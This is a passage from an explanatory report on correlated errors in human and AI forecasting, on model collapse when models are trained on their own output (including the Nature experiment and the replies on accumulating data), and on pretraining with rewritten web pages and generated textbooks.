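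Most of the answers that Jiang and colleagues collected may have been good. A person who needs one metaphor for a wedding speech loses nothing if a stranger gets the same one. But a developer who wants varied training stories can't expect to get them just by using five generators instead of one. Even with a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8.

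### When people copy each other, and when one forecaster is better

People lose their independence easily. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* that when people could see each other's estimates, the estimates converged without becoming more accurate. If this raised the correlation from 0.2 to 0.6, a hundred people would be worth 1.7 independent sources instead of 4.8. They would also agree more, so someone who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust them more even though they had become less informative. The models in the Fermi study behaved similarly after reading each other's answers.

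One good forecaster can also be more accurate than a varied crowd. The formula implies that the typical error of a crowd's average cannot fall below √ρ times the typical error of its members. If the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.2, this minimum is 45 per cent of a member's typical error. A single source with a typical error below that beats the plain average of the crowd, however many people join it.

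Forecasting programs built on language models have improved enough to make this practical. On 5 September 2026, one of them won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other programs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

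The result does not prove that one program beats a crowd, because the Cup ranks entrants individually, and the average of the human entrants' forecasts might have done better than any of them. The human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. The winning program may also combine several opinions, since some of the best systems use models from several companies to research different parts of a question and debate the answer.

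Earlier in 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions with the combined forecasts of the best programs. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the programs scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals were narrowly ahead, but the difference could be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the programs had scored −20. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every program in the 2026 test.

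In the same test, the best single program scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten programs did better, at around −2. Teams of thirty or more did clearly worse, presumably because the extra members were weaker. The results were too noisy to show which small team size was best, but they fit the theory that a few good sources with somewhat different errors are better than one, and that adding poor ones makes the forecasts worse.

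*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's tests, describes two systems that include the model Grok because its errors differ from those of the other models. Turkmen and colleagues automated this kind of choice with a method that picks each new model for the information it adds to those already chosen. On three sets of questions, the method did better than picking the most accurate models. In one medical example, a group of four models from different companies was right, while a group made up mostly of OpenAI models was wrong despite its higher average accuracy.

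Spiro's correlation of 0.77 shouldn't be applied to these newer systems, because the three models in that study were older and had no access to news. Two current programs that run different searches may find different facts, which should make their errors less alike. If both read the same agency report, their errors will again be similar.

Human forecasters now also use AI for much of their research, so they can pick up mistakes as well as knowledge from the models. Using AI may still be worthwhile. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from a model made forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. If everyone's typical error falls by a quarter, the correlation between errors in a crowd of 100 can rise from 0.2 to about 0.36 before the crowd's average forecast becomes less accurate than it was without AI.

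Conditional questions, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute think programs are still worse than the best people at these questions.

### Observation without a person

The programs' success in tournaments depends on news that people gathered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how the company's program read official results of an Ethiopian election in Amharic. Reading them directly avoids mistakes that journalists might have introduced, but people still cast and counted the votes.

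Many observations do not require people. Satellites photograph harvests in places no reporter visits. Like river gauges, they observe events independently, whereas five models trained on one article all rely on the same account. The agents that Silver and Sutton propose would also make their own observations. An agent can already run a program to see whether it crashes, and with a laboratory robot it could test whether a new glue holds.

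Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones, in instruments as in people. Two thermometers that share a faulty power supply are not independent, and a hundred gauges with the same software fault can all read 20 centimetres too high. Agents that are copies of one model can also share a mistaken way of using their instruments. Suppose a hundred copies each measure the temperature of a lake with their own thermometer. The thermometers' random errors mostly cancel, but if every copy has learned to measure at the surface, the average will be a poor estimate for the whole lake, even though it gives the surface temperature very precisely.

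People who use the lake go to different places for different reasons. A swimmer may have felt a cold spring near the far bank, and an angler may know which end freezes first. Nobody sent them to collect data, so their observations don't depend on somebody having thought of the right question. This is an advantage today, but it comes from where people happen to be and what they care about. Developers could shrink it by giving agents different equipment and sending them to different places.

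*Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that language models lack the unspoken sense of how things usually go that people get from experience. But its author now considers this sense less important to forecasting than he once did, because a program can replace much of it with research that would take a person a week.

People are harder to replace as a source when the question is about their own intentions or experience. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its nurses will vote to strike. A model can study past votes and a camera can count the people at union meetings, but each nurse knows her own intention in a way that neither can. Her answer can still be wrong, because she may be unsure, change her mind or lie.

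The nurses' answers will also be correlated, because they talk to each other. When people estimate the size of a crowd, talking to each other makes their answers less useful, because it doesn't change the size of the crowd. But if one nurse persuades another to strike, she changes how the second nurse will vote, so their agreement is part of what the hospital is trying to forecast.

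## Models trained repeatedly on their own output

When each model is trained on the output of the one before, it copies that model's errors and adds some of its own. Over successive rounds, the models lose rare cases and later become less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. The translation experiment with news stories did not train new models between rounds, so only the text changed.

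### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n men, fits a bell curve to them and throws the measurements away. She has a computer draw n imaginary heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. The standard method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean x̄:

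s² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

This comes out slightly too small on average, because the points in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. If the sample came from a curve with variance σ², the expected value of s² is (1 − 1/n)σ². Every round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds it is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ²

where σ² is now the variance of the real heights. With n = 100, about 37 per cent is left after 100 rounds and less than 0.005 per cent after 1,000. A typical run is worse than this average, which a few lucky runs pull up. The median run has only about 13 per cent left after 100 rounds.

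The curve also moves, because each sample's mean is a little off by chance and the next round starts from that mean. After t rounds, the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true one is σ²[1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵗ], which equals the expected loss of variance. If real heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the mean is typically off by between 5 and 6 cm after 100 rounds.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The variance then no longer shrinks on average, but it still collapses. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks, just as a price that rises by 10 per cent and then falls by 10 per cent ends up lower. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the corrected variance also goes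 to zero with probability 1. Their Nature paper made the problem widely known.

Shrinking variance affects rare cases first. About 1 man in 740 is more than three standard deviations taller than average, which in this example means over 196 cm. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, only about 1 draw in 3 million will be that tall. Heights within a centimetre of the average become only about 1.6 times as common.

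In text, rare things can disappear. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 sentences that each name one pet, and it reproduces each animal's share exactly. An animal with share q is missing from the next 1,000 sentences with probability (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 37 per cent for a gecko that appears once and about 1 in 23,000 for a rabbit that appears ten times. An animal that is missing once has a share of zero and cannot come back, so after enough rounds only one animal is left. The chance that it is the gecko is 1 in 1,000, the gecko's original share.

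### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then received each block and generated the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations. They repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

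Each model's score is its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on real articles. When later generations were trained without any real articles, their perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation's training data also included a random 10 per cent of the original data, perplexity got only slightly worse. This difference may not be due only to the real data, because the models that received it also trained for ten passes over their data instead of five.

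Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning, so later generations kept much of what the first had learned. But some of what the models wrote was absurd. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with other church architecture, though it mixed up dates, while the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

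The later models lost variety, generating more and more sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also invented a small share of sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. Penalizing repetition made the later models worse, so repetitive phrases did not cause these changes.

The models generated text with beam search, which probably sped up the loss. The search followed the five most probable continuations and kept the best. This removes unusual wording that would not have been lost by chance. Published chatbot text usually comes from a sampler with more randomness, and the prompts cover many different subjects.

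A more basic objection is that no developer trains models this way. Rylan Schaeffer, in *Comments on Shumailov et al*, points out that the experiment discarded all or most of the old data each time and kept the training set the same size. By contrast, the training data for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three versions. Schaeffer also notes that, even in this experiment, models did better when 10 per cent of the data was real.

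### Replacing old data and adding to it

Schaeffer also co-wrote the best-known reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), which compares replacing the old data every round with keeping it and adding the new data. The paper proves how the two differ for linear regression, building on an earlier proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues for replacement.

A linear regression might predict the price of a house from its size, its age and other features. The real data consist of T houses, each described by d numbers, and each price is a weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from the real prices. It then generates new prices for the same houses, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. If every model sees only its predecessor's prices, the expected squared error of the nth model,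 beyond the unavoidable noise, is

E(replace) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

If every model learns from the real prices and all the generated ones so far, it is

E(accumulate) = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the estimated weights by only 1/i as much as it would on its own. The error is squared, so this shift contributes 1/i² to the sum.

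Part of this benefit might come simply from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also considered a training set that grows at the same rate but contains only output from the latest model. The terms then shrink as 1/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit.

| Models in sequence | Replacing | Replacing with ever larger sets | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
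| 10 | 10 | About 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | About 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. None is below 1, so generated prices never improve on the real ones in this setting. The setting also somewhat favors the models, because the houses never change. If only one house in the data is a windmill, it stays in the data every round, and only its price is generated. The proof therefore covers errors in the answers but not whether rare inputs disappear.

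The experiments with neural networks address that question more directly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Over five rounds, the error on held-out stories rose with replacement but stayed the same or fell with accumulation. The stories used as real data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these models never saw human writing, although this matters little for the comparison. A model that predicted the shapes of molecules behaved similarly over eight rounds, but most of its deterioration under replacement came in the first round.

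The results for photographs of faces were less reassuring. When generated images replaced the earlier training data, the faces became nearly identical. When generated images were added to the earlier data instead, the error still rose, but much more slowly, and the generator kept the main differences between people, such as gender. However, it no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Most of the faces were fine, so a developer who looked only at the average error would have missed this loss, which would matter to anyone who needed images of people with glasses.

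### Fixed budgets and scarce data

Accumulation takes more compute with each round of training because the dataset keeps growing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, tested a third arrangement in which all data are kept but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. In five kinds of task, including fine-tuning and pretraining language models, the error was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

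They also worked out what happens to the bell curve when old samples are kept. The expected variance no longer goes to zero but settles at

σ² × sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For n = 100 this is 98.4 per cent of the original variance. Replacing the old data instead of keeping it would leave 37 per cent after 100 rounds and almost nothing in the end.

In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested when adding synthetic data helps. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on mixtures of real examples from HelpSteer2 (a set of instructions and answers) and examples that a fine-tuned copy of the model had generated. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones reduced the error, and about 1,024 synthetic examples worked best. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always did harm, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data.

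The threshold of 1,024 is specific to this model and dataset. The benefit for small sets probably arose because the generator had itself been trained on HelpSteer2, so its output carried information from real examples that the small mixtures left out. That limits the finding's use, because a developer who has only 500 real examples can't train a generator on 12,000.

### Old human data and new human data

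Accumulation protects what people wrote before the process began. It cannot supply anything they have written since. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied what happens when some new human data arrive every round. Their model is a very simple language model that only estimates how often each word follows a given context. In each round it learns from n examples, of which a share α is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. If R₀ is the expected squared error after the first round, on human text alone, the error in the long run is

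R = R₀ / [1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²]

When α is 1, this is R₀. When α is 0, it is nR₀, the error of a model that always produces the same word. For large n, a modest share of human text prevents most of that increase. The error is about 1.3 times R₀ if half the text is human, and about 5 times R₀ if a tenth is.

These figures assume that the training set stays the same size. If it grows without limit and α stays above some fixed level, the error goes to zero, even though the human examples aren't labeled as human. Without fresh human text, later models cannot do better than the first, whether developers replace the old data or add to it, as one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

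### One real data point in every round

In May 2026, several news outlets reported that a single human-made data point could prevent model collapse. The claim comes from *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a mathematical paper on exponential families, a large class of models that includes the bell curve, coin flips and many models from physics. Physical Review Letters published the final version, with Di Sarra as a fourth author, on 14 May 2026.

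A model in an exponential family gives an outcome s the probability

f(s) = exp(θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …) / Z

where the φ's are the features the model keeps track of, the θ's are its parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters so that the model's average for each feature equals the average in the sample. For a coin, the only feature is whether it lands heads. If 30 of 50 flips are heads, the fitted model gives heads a probability of 60 per cent.

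The next 50 flips come from this model, so their expected share of heads is also 60 per cent. The actual share might be 54 or 66 per cent, and that becomes the model's new value. A quantity whose expected next value is always its current value is called a martingale. Nothing pulls it back towards the true value, so it wanders. Eventually all 50 flips come up heads, or all come up tails, and from then on the model produces nothing else. The pets disappear for the same reason. Matteo Marsili thinks the same mathematics could help describe word of mouth and how culture passes between generations, according to ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where he works.

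Now let each round include one flip of the real coin. Even if the model has reached 100 per cent heads, a real tail will turn up eventually and move it away again, so it can never get stuck for good. More generally, suppose that each round contains M generated data points and m from outside, and that M is large. Jangjoo and colleagues show that the parameters θ then settle into a long-run distribution proportional to

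exp(−2m D(q, θ))

Here q is the distribution the outside data come from, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model's probabilities fit q. M does not appear in the formula, so the model wanders just as far in the long run with a million generated points per round as with a thousand, though more slowly.

For a fair coin, the formula implies that one real flip per round prevents collapse but leaves the long-run distribution of the model's estimate flat. The model is as likely to put the chance of heads at 3 per cent as at 50, so its estimate gives almost no information about the coin.

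With m real flips per round, the estimate's typical error is the same as from flipping the real coin 2m + 1 times and ignoring the model. That is 29 percentage points for one real flip per round and 3.5 points for a hundred. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula gives the same result when α is m/n and n is large. Over 1,000 rounds, one real flip per round adds up to 1,000 flips, and an estimate from all 1,000 together would typically be off by only 1.6 points.

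The model does worse on rare cases. Suppose the real coin lands heads once in a hundred flips. With one real flip per round and a very large number of generated ones, the formula implies that the model's estimate of the chance of heads is below 1 in 10,000 about 85 per cent of the time. The estimate recovers whenever a real flip lands heads, but most of the time the model generates almost no heads.

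The outside data don't have to be true, either. In the formula, q is the source of the outside data, and the model's estimates gather around whatever that source provides. If somebody added a copy of the mistaken flood report to every round, the models would keep some variety and put the water at about three metres. In some models, a prior (a built-in preference for certain parameter values) prevents collapse without any outside data. A prior would keep the coin model from getting stuck without supplying any information about the coin.

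King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports that one outside data point was enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". That is fair for the models in the paper, but it means one point in every round, and "collapse" means getting stuck. Jangjoo and colleagues saw something similar in restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple neural networks, and hope to test larger ones, but they caution that large networks have far more parameters than the statistical theory assumes. A developer who added one human page to a trillion generated ones would benefit very little.

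### Eight meanings of "model collapse"

Much of the disagreement about model collapse comes from how the term is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, some of which lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. In one study, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round of training and then stopped rising. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had levelled off.

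The experiment in Nature has a similar problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the error in the language-model results from its 2023 preprint rose at first, then fell back to between 12.5 and 50 per cent above the first model's. They count this as collapse only in the sense that the later models produced text the original would never have produced. In their bell-curve theorem, Shumailov and colleagues also prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the true one grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts from its true value, although readers might mistakenly attribute the growth to the vanishing tails.

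The assessments in this table rest partly on the forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues and partly on the experiments above.

| What "collapse" can mean | Relevance to pretraining on web text |
|---|---|
| Average error rises disastrously | Unlikely while developers keep human data |
| Average error rises at all | Plausible, but the rise may be small |
| Average error grows without limit | Seen mainly when old data are discarded |
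| Variety falls to almost nothing | Far too slow to matter with very large datasets |
| Additional data improve the model less than before | Possible, and so far little understood |
| Whole kinds of content vanish or blur together | Possible, especially for small groups |
| Rare cases vanish | The most likely harm |
| Models produce things the original data never would | Possible, and dependent on filtering |

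Average error is a poor way to detect the loss of rare cases. Suppose that 99 per cent of text is ordinary and 1 per cent concerns rare subjects, and that a model has the same error on both. If a new model's error falls by 5 per cent on ordinary text but doubles on rare subjects, its average error still falls by about 4 per cent, so a company that tracks only the average would release the model without noticing the loss.

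The two kinds of loss also happen at very different speeds. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if training worked like the example with the pets, total collapse would take a number of rounds that grows with the size of the dataset. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before they noticed anything. Population geneticists use the same mathematics for genes that drift in a small population, and they have found that the expected time to total collapse is at most about two rounds per data point. This is reassuring about total collapse, but an item that occurs only once, like the gecko, has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the dataset has a thousand entries or a quadrillion.

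Real training is less damaging than this, because developers keep most of the old data and because a language model can learn about geckos from text about other lizards. But old data can't cover new facts. If a new gecko disease appears in 2027 and only one vet writes about it, a model may not learn about it, because her page will be one among all the generated pages about gecko care.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that AI text on the web probably won't make future models useless, contrary to popular belief, and that the loss of rare cases deserves more attention than it gets. The evidence supports both points. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote all three papers that defend accumulation, so the experiments on it are less independent than they look. But the central results are proofs that anyone can check, and Bakshi and Chakraborty, who worked on none of those papers, agree that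 accumulation prevents the worst outcome but find that it brings no improvement.

### Looking for collapse in deployed models

Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported in May 2026 that model collapse had not happened in any deployed AI system. In the same article, Yasser Roudi, who co-authored the result on single data points, calls model collapse "an almost existential threat" and gives the example of a hospital system that misreads brain scans. These statements are compatible because a danger can be real before it has harmed anyone, but the hospital example is hypothetical.

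*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey from August, is more cautious than the defenders of accumulation. It reports that models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data collapse when the synthetic share exceeds a limit, which depends on the task. Collapse is more likely if the first model was weak or the share of real data is very small. This does not contradict the regression result, in which the share of real data shrinks towards zero without disaster, because whether there is a limit depends on how the data are mixed, how much the training set grows and which definition of collapse a researcher uses.

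The lack of visible collapse is about what the theory predicts. If roughly 24 per cent of each round's text came from models, as on the web today, and the rest were fresh human writing, Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula predicts that the long-run error would be only about 6 per cent higher than for a model trained on human text alone. Real models are far more complicated than the formula allows, but an effect this small would be easy to miss when developers are also using more data, more computing and better filters.

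Live Science suggests that bland or increasingly inaccurate answers could be signs of minor collapse, but such answers can have other causes. Language models invented facts even when nearly all their training text was written by people, and post-training can also make answers more alike.

A more informative test would be a controlled comparison in which a developer trains two models of the same size in the same way, one on web pages from before 2022 and one on recent pages. The developer would then ask both about subjects that only a handful of pages in either collection cover, choosing ones that people still write about. If the model trained on recent pages did as well as the other on a common subject such as dogs but clearly worse on a rare one such as geckos, that would be early model collapse, even if its average score were higher.

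## Generated textbooks and rewritten web pages

The experiments on model collapse mostly fed a model's output back into training with little selection. Developers who deliberately generate training text have more control, because they choose what the generator starts from and how much human text to mix in. For pretraining, they mainly have a model write new textbook-style passages or rewrite existing web pages.

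### Where the facts come from

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, an October 2025 study by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, used both recipes with the same small generator, Mistral 7B. To write a textbook, the generator first turned a web page into a ten-chapter outline for a particular audience, such as schoolchildren or experts. It then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. The chapters were about 450 tokens long and often included exercises.

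One of the web pages was about spring training for the Baltimore Orioles baseball team. The outline lists Ed Smith Stadium and the Gulf Coast League as the team's two main training fields, but the second is a league. The generator no longer has the web page when it writes the chapter, so it cannot use the page to correct the mistake. It also has to fill in anything the outline leaves out, either from what it has already learned about baseball or by making it up.

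A generator that rewrites a web page can take its facts from that page. Another example in the study is a shop's page for an intercooler, a part that cools the air going into a Porsche's engine. When the generator rewrote the page in the style of Wikipedia, it removed leftover menu text and kept the figures, but added that the part was "an ideal choice". A second version, written as questions and answers, had two errors. It gave the original part's cooling area as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", but the stock unit is the original part. It also included a question about where the bolts go, because the page had said that the cooler "bolts in".

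Training on generated textbooks became famous in 2023 through Microsoft's phi models. They had fewer than 2 billion parameters and were trained on generated textbooks and web text, yet they outperformed some models ten times their size. Rewriting web pages became popular the following year, partly because a small, inexpensive model can do it.

### Mixtures beat either kind of text alone

For their study, Meta and its partners trained more than a thousand models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on 1 to 200 billion tokens. Some models learned only from Common Crawl, some only from one kind of generated text, and some from mixtures. They then measured each model's loss, or prediction error, on human writing that included patents, court opinions and film subtitles.

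Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages. But a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary pages reached the same loss as ordinary pages alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training, at least with larger amounts of data. Generated textbooks alone gave notably higher loss than web pages. A model trained on a mixture with one-third textbooks reached lower loss than one trained only on web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but with two-thirds textbooks its loss remained higher.

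A finer search found that the best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent, but this figure is imprecise because the search tested 20 and 50 per cent and nothing in between. The best share of textbooks was often below 5 per cent for small models and small amounts of data, and rose with scale.

The speed-up also depends on what the rewritten pages are compared with. The web text in this study was unfiltered, so the generator acted partly as a filter when it removed menus and repaired broken sentences. DatologyAI, a company that sells training data, claims in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that a model with 8 billion parameters learned 7.7 times as fast from its rewritten mixture as from a web collection with minimal filtering. DatologyAI had started from a selected set of good pages, which probably accounts for some of the gain. The reported speed-up was 2.7 times when the comparison was with Nvidia's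 rewritten pages, which were also made from good sources.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, from Hugging Face, compared synthetic text with a stronger baseline, the well-filtered web collection DCLM. It trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on twelve benchmarks. DCLM gave an average score of 13.8. When half the training text was pages rewritten as mathematical word problems, the average was 15.3. Pages rewritten as tables, tutorials or lists of questions also beat DCLM, but most plainer rewrites, such as summaries and Wikipedia-style prose, did not. Cosmopedia, the collection of generated textbooks and stories, scored only 10.3.

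A small model can learn more per word from generated text than from the average web page, and sometimes more than from a good one. A plausible reason is that rewriting spells out what the page leaves implicit. For example, if a page says that a gecko eats six crickets every other day, a model can write a word problem about how many crickets the owner needs for 30 days and work through the answer, 90, though the feeding advice still comes from the person who kept the gecko.

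BeyondWeb tests whether generated textbooks help because they pass on a large generator's knowledge. Asking a model only to summarise web pages produced training text as good as Cosmopedia. This suggests that much of the textbooks' benefit came from packing more information into each word, which a summary of a human page can also do.

### Why studies disagree about the best share

Hugging Face got the best results with 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text, about twice the share in the Meta study. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer a likely explanation in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, because they measured several abilities in the same models. They used pages that the small model SmolLM2 had rewritten for FinePhrase, and fitted a formula that predicts loss from model size, the amount of text and the share of rewrites.

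| Study | Measure | Best share of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | Loss on varied human writing | About 30% |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Twelve benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on varied human writing | 32% at the largest budget |
| Roberts and colleagues | Question answering | Levels off at about 77% |
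| Roberts and colleagues | Mathematics and code | 100% at larger budgets |

A developer who cares about exam-style questions will therefore want much more rewritten text than one who wants a model to handle every kind of writing. Similarly, Hugging Face found that models trained only on rewritten pages did worse on tests of everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible way to do a household task, and that adding original web pages restored much of that ability. How much the original pages helped depended on the format of the rewritten text. Models trained on tutorials scored 12.3 without web pages and 14.3 with them, while models trained on word problems scored 15.2 and 15.3.

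The best share of synthetic text also seems to grow with the model or the computing budget. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), it was about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. The larger model was tested with only three amounts of synthetic text and did best with the largest, so its best share may be higher. The Meta study predicted the opposite for large models trained on a fixed amount of text. The question is still open for models of the size that leading companies train.

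A bigger generator helps surprisingly little. In the Meta study, a generator with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further gain. Hugging Face found that 1 billion parameters were usually enough. Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely the model followed instructions. SmolLM2's word problems were better training material than Qwen 3's, although SmolLM2 gave a complete solution in only 68 per cent of cases and Qwen 3 always included both a problem and a solution. Qwen 3's texts were less varied, with 7,619 out of 10,000 opening with the word "Problem".

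### Models that outperform their rewriter

Roberts and colleagues tested whether a model trained on rewrites can be better than the model that wrote them. Their model had 22 billion parameters, and rewrites made up 32 per cent of its training data. It predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, though its training took about a tenth as much computing as SmolLM2's.

This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters, and a 22-billion-parameter model trained on web pages alone already beat it on six of the sources. The rewrites helped most on computer code, which accounts for a third of the average gain, and made almost no difference on ordinary web text. SmolLM2's training data included large collections of code and mathematics that the web pages lacked, and some of that material evidently carried over into the rewrites. The human source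 of a rewrite is therefore sometimes a programmer whose work was in the rewriter's training data, as well as the author of the page.

Rewriting also takes computing. Roberts and colleagues estimate the total as

C = 6ND + 4N′RD

where N is the number of parameters in the model being trained, N′ the number in the rewriter, D the number of training tokens and R the share of rewrites. The rewriting adds a fraction 2N′R/3N to the cost of training, which is under 2 per cent for the model above but 21 per cent if the rewriter is as large as the model it serves. The formula leaves out the cost of training the rewriter in the first place.

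A second experiment removed most of the rewriter's outside knowledge. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on nothing but 5 billion tokens of web text from before 2023 and a thousand examples from a stronger model that showed it how to rewrite. They then trained a new model of the same size on the original pages and the rewrites. More than three passes over the web pages alone made the results worse. When rewrites were added, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was still improving slightly at a computing budget equivalent to 24 passes. The best mixture tested at that budget was 71 per cent rewrites.

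This is the best evidence that rewriting can help without a more knowledgeable teacher. The rewrites added almost no new information to the human pages, but seeing the same material as a table, a tutorial and a set of questions helped the model learn it. For forecasters, this means that if a result from small models holds for large ones, rewriting lets developers usefully apply perhaps eight times as much computing to the same fixed stock of human text as repetition alone would.

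Rewriting can also lose facts, as it did in the Danish news articles. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents averaged 1,243 tokens and their Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708, partly because of a length limit. Some of the missing text was surely padding, but keeping the originals in the training set preserves any facts the rewrites dropped.

### What developers say they did

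Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that it had rewritten passages in different styles and checked that each version kept the original meaning. In one comparison, a model trained once on each of ten rewrites of every passage answered about 29 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly, against about 24 per cent for a model trained ten times on the original passages. *LegalOne* (2026) adopted a similar method for legal texts.

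Other developers have used rewriting on a very large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, more than half the size of Llama 3's training set. About 6.5 trillion of them came from rephrasing web text. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model whose developers had too little good Korean text, describes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for a collection of 19.7 trillion. The synthetic share reached 64 per cent in later phases of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on another Korean model, describes both recipes: reasoning examples based on existing documents, and passages of general knowledge written from a list of topics.

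BeyondWeb lists Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers have reported using or benefiting from rewriting. The claim may be overstated for GPT-5, since the paper elsewhere says only that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data in general.

None of these reports shows how good the same model would have been without synthetic text. They do show that companies think synthetic text is worth a lot of computing, and that they still collect human text. They also show a shared source, Nvidia's public Nemotron collection, which contains both original and rewritten pages. It supplied about 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion training tokens for *Motif 3* (2026). If many developers train on the same rewrites, their models may learn the same mistakes from them.

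### Replacing people's examples in fine-tuning

A few hundred human examples can make a visible difference in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining, where the datasets are far larger. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) studied eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. They gave GPT-3.5 a text and a few human examples and had it generate new claims or questions with their answers. They then fine-tuned a Llama model on sets of constant size in which they gradually replaced human examples with synthetic ones.

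On almost all the datasets, performance fell only slightly until 90 per cent of the examples were synthetic, then dropped sharply as synthetic examples replaced the last 10 per cent. With training sets of 5,000 examples, models given 125 human examples were reliably better than models given none. The pattern was the same when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

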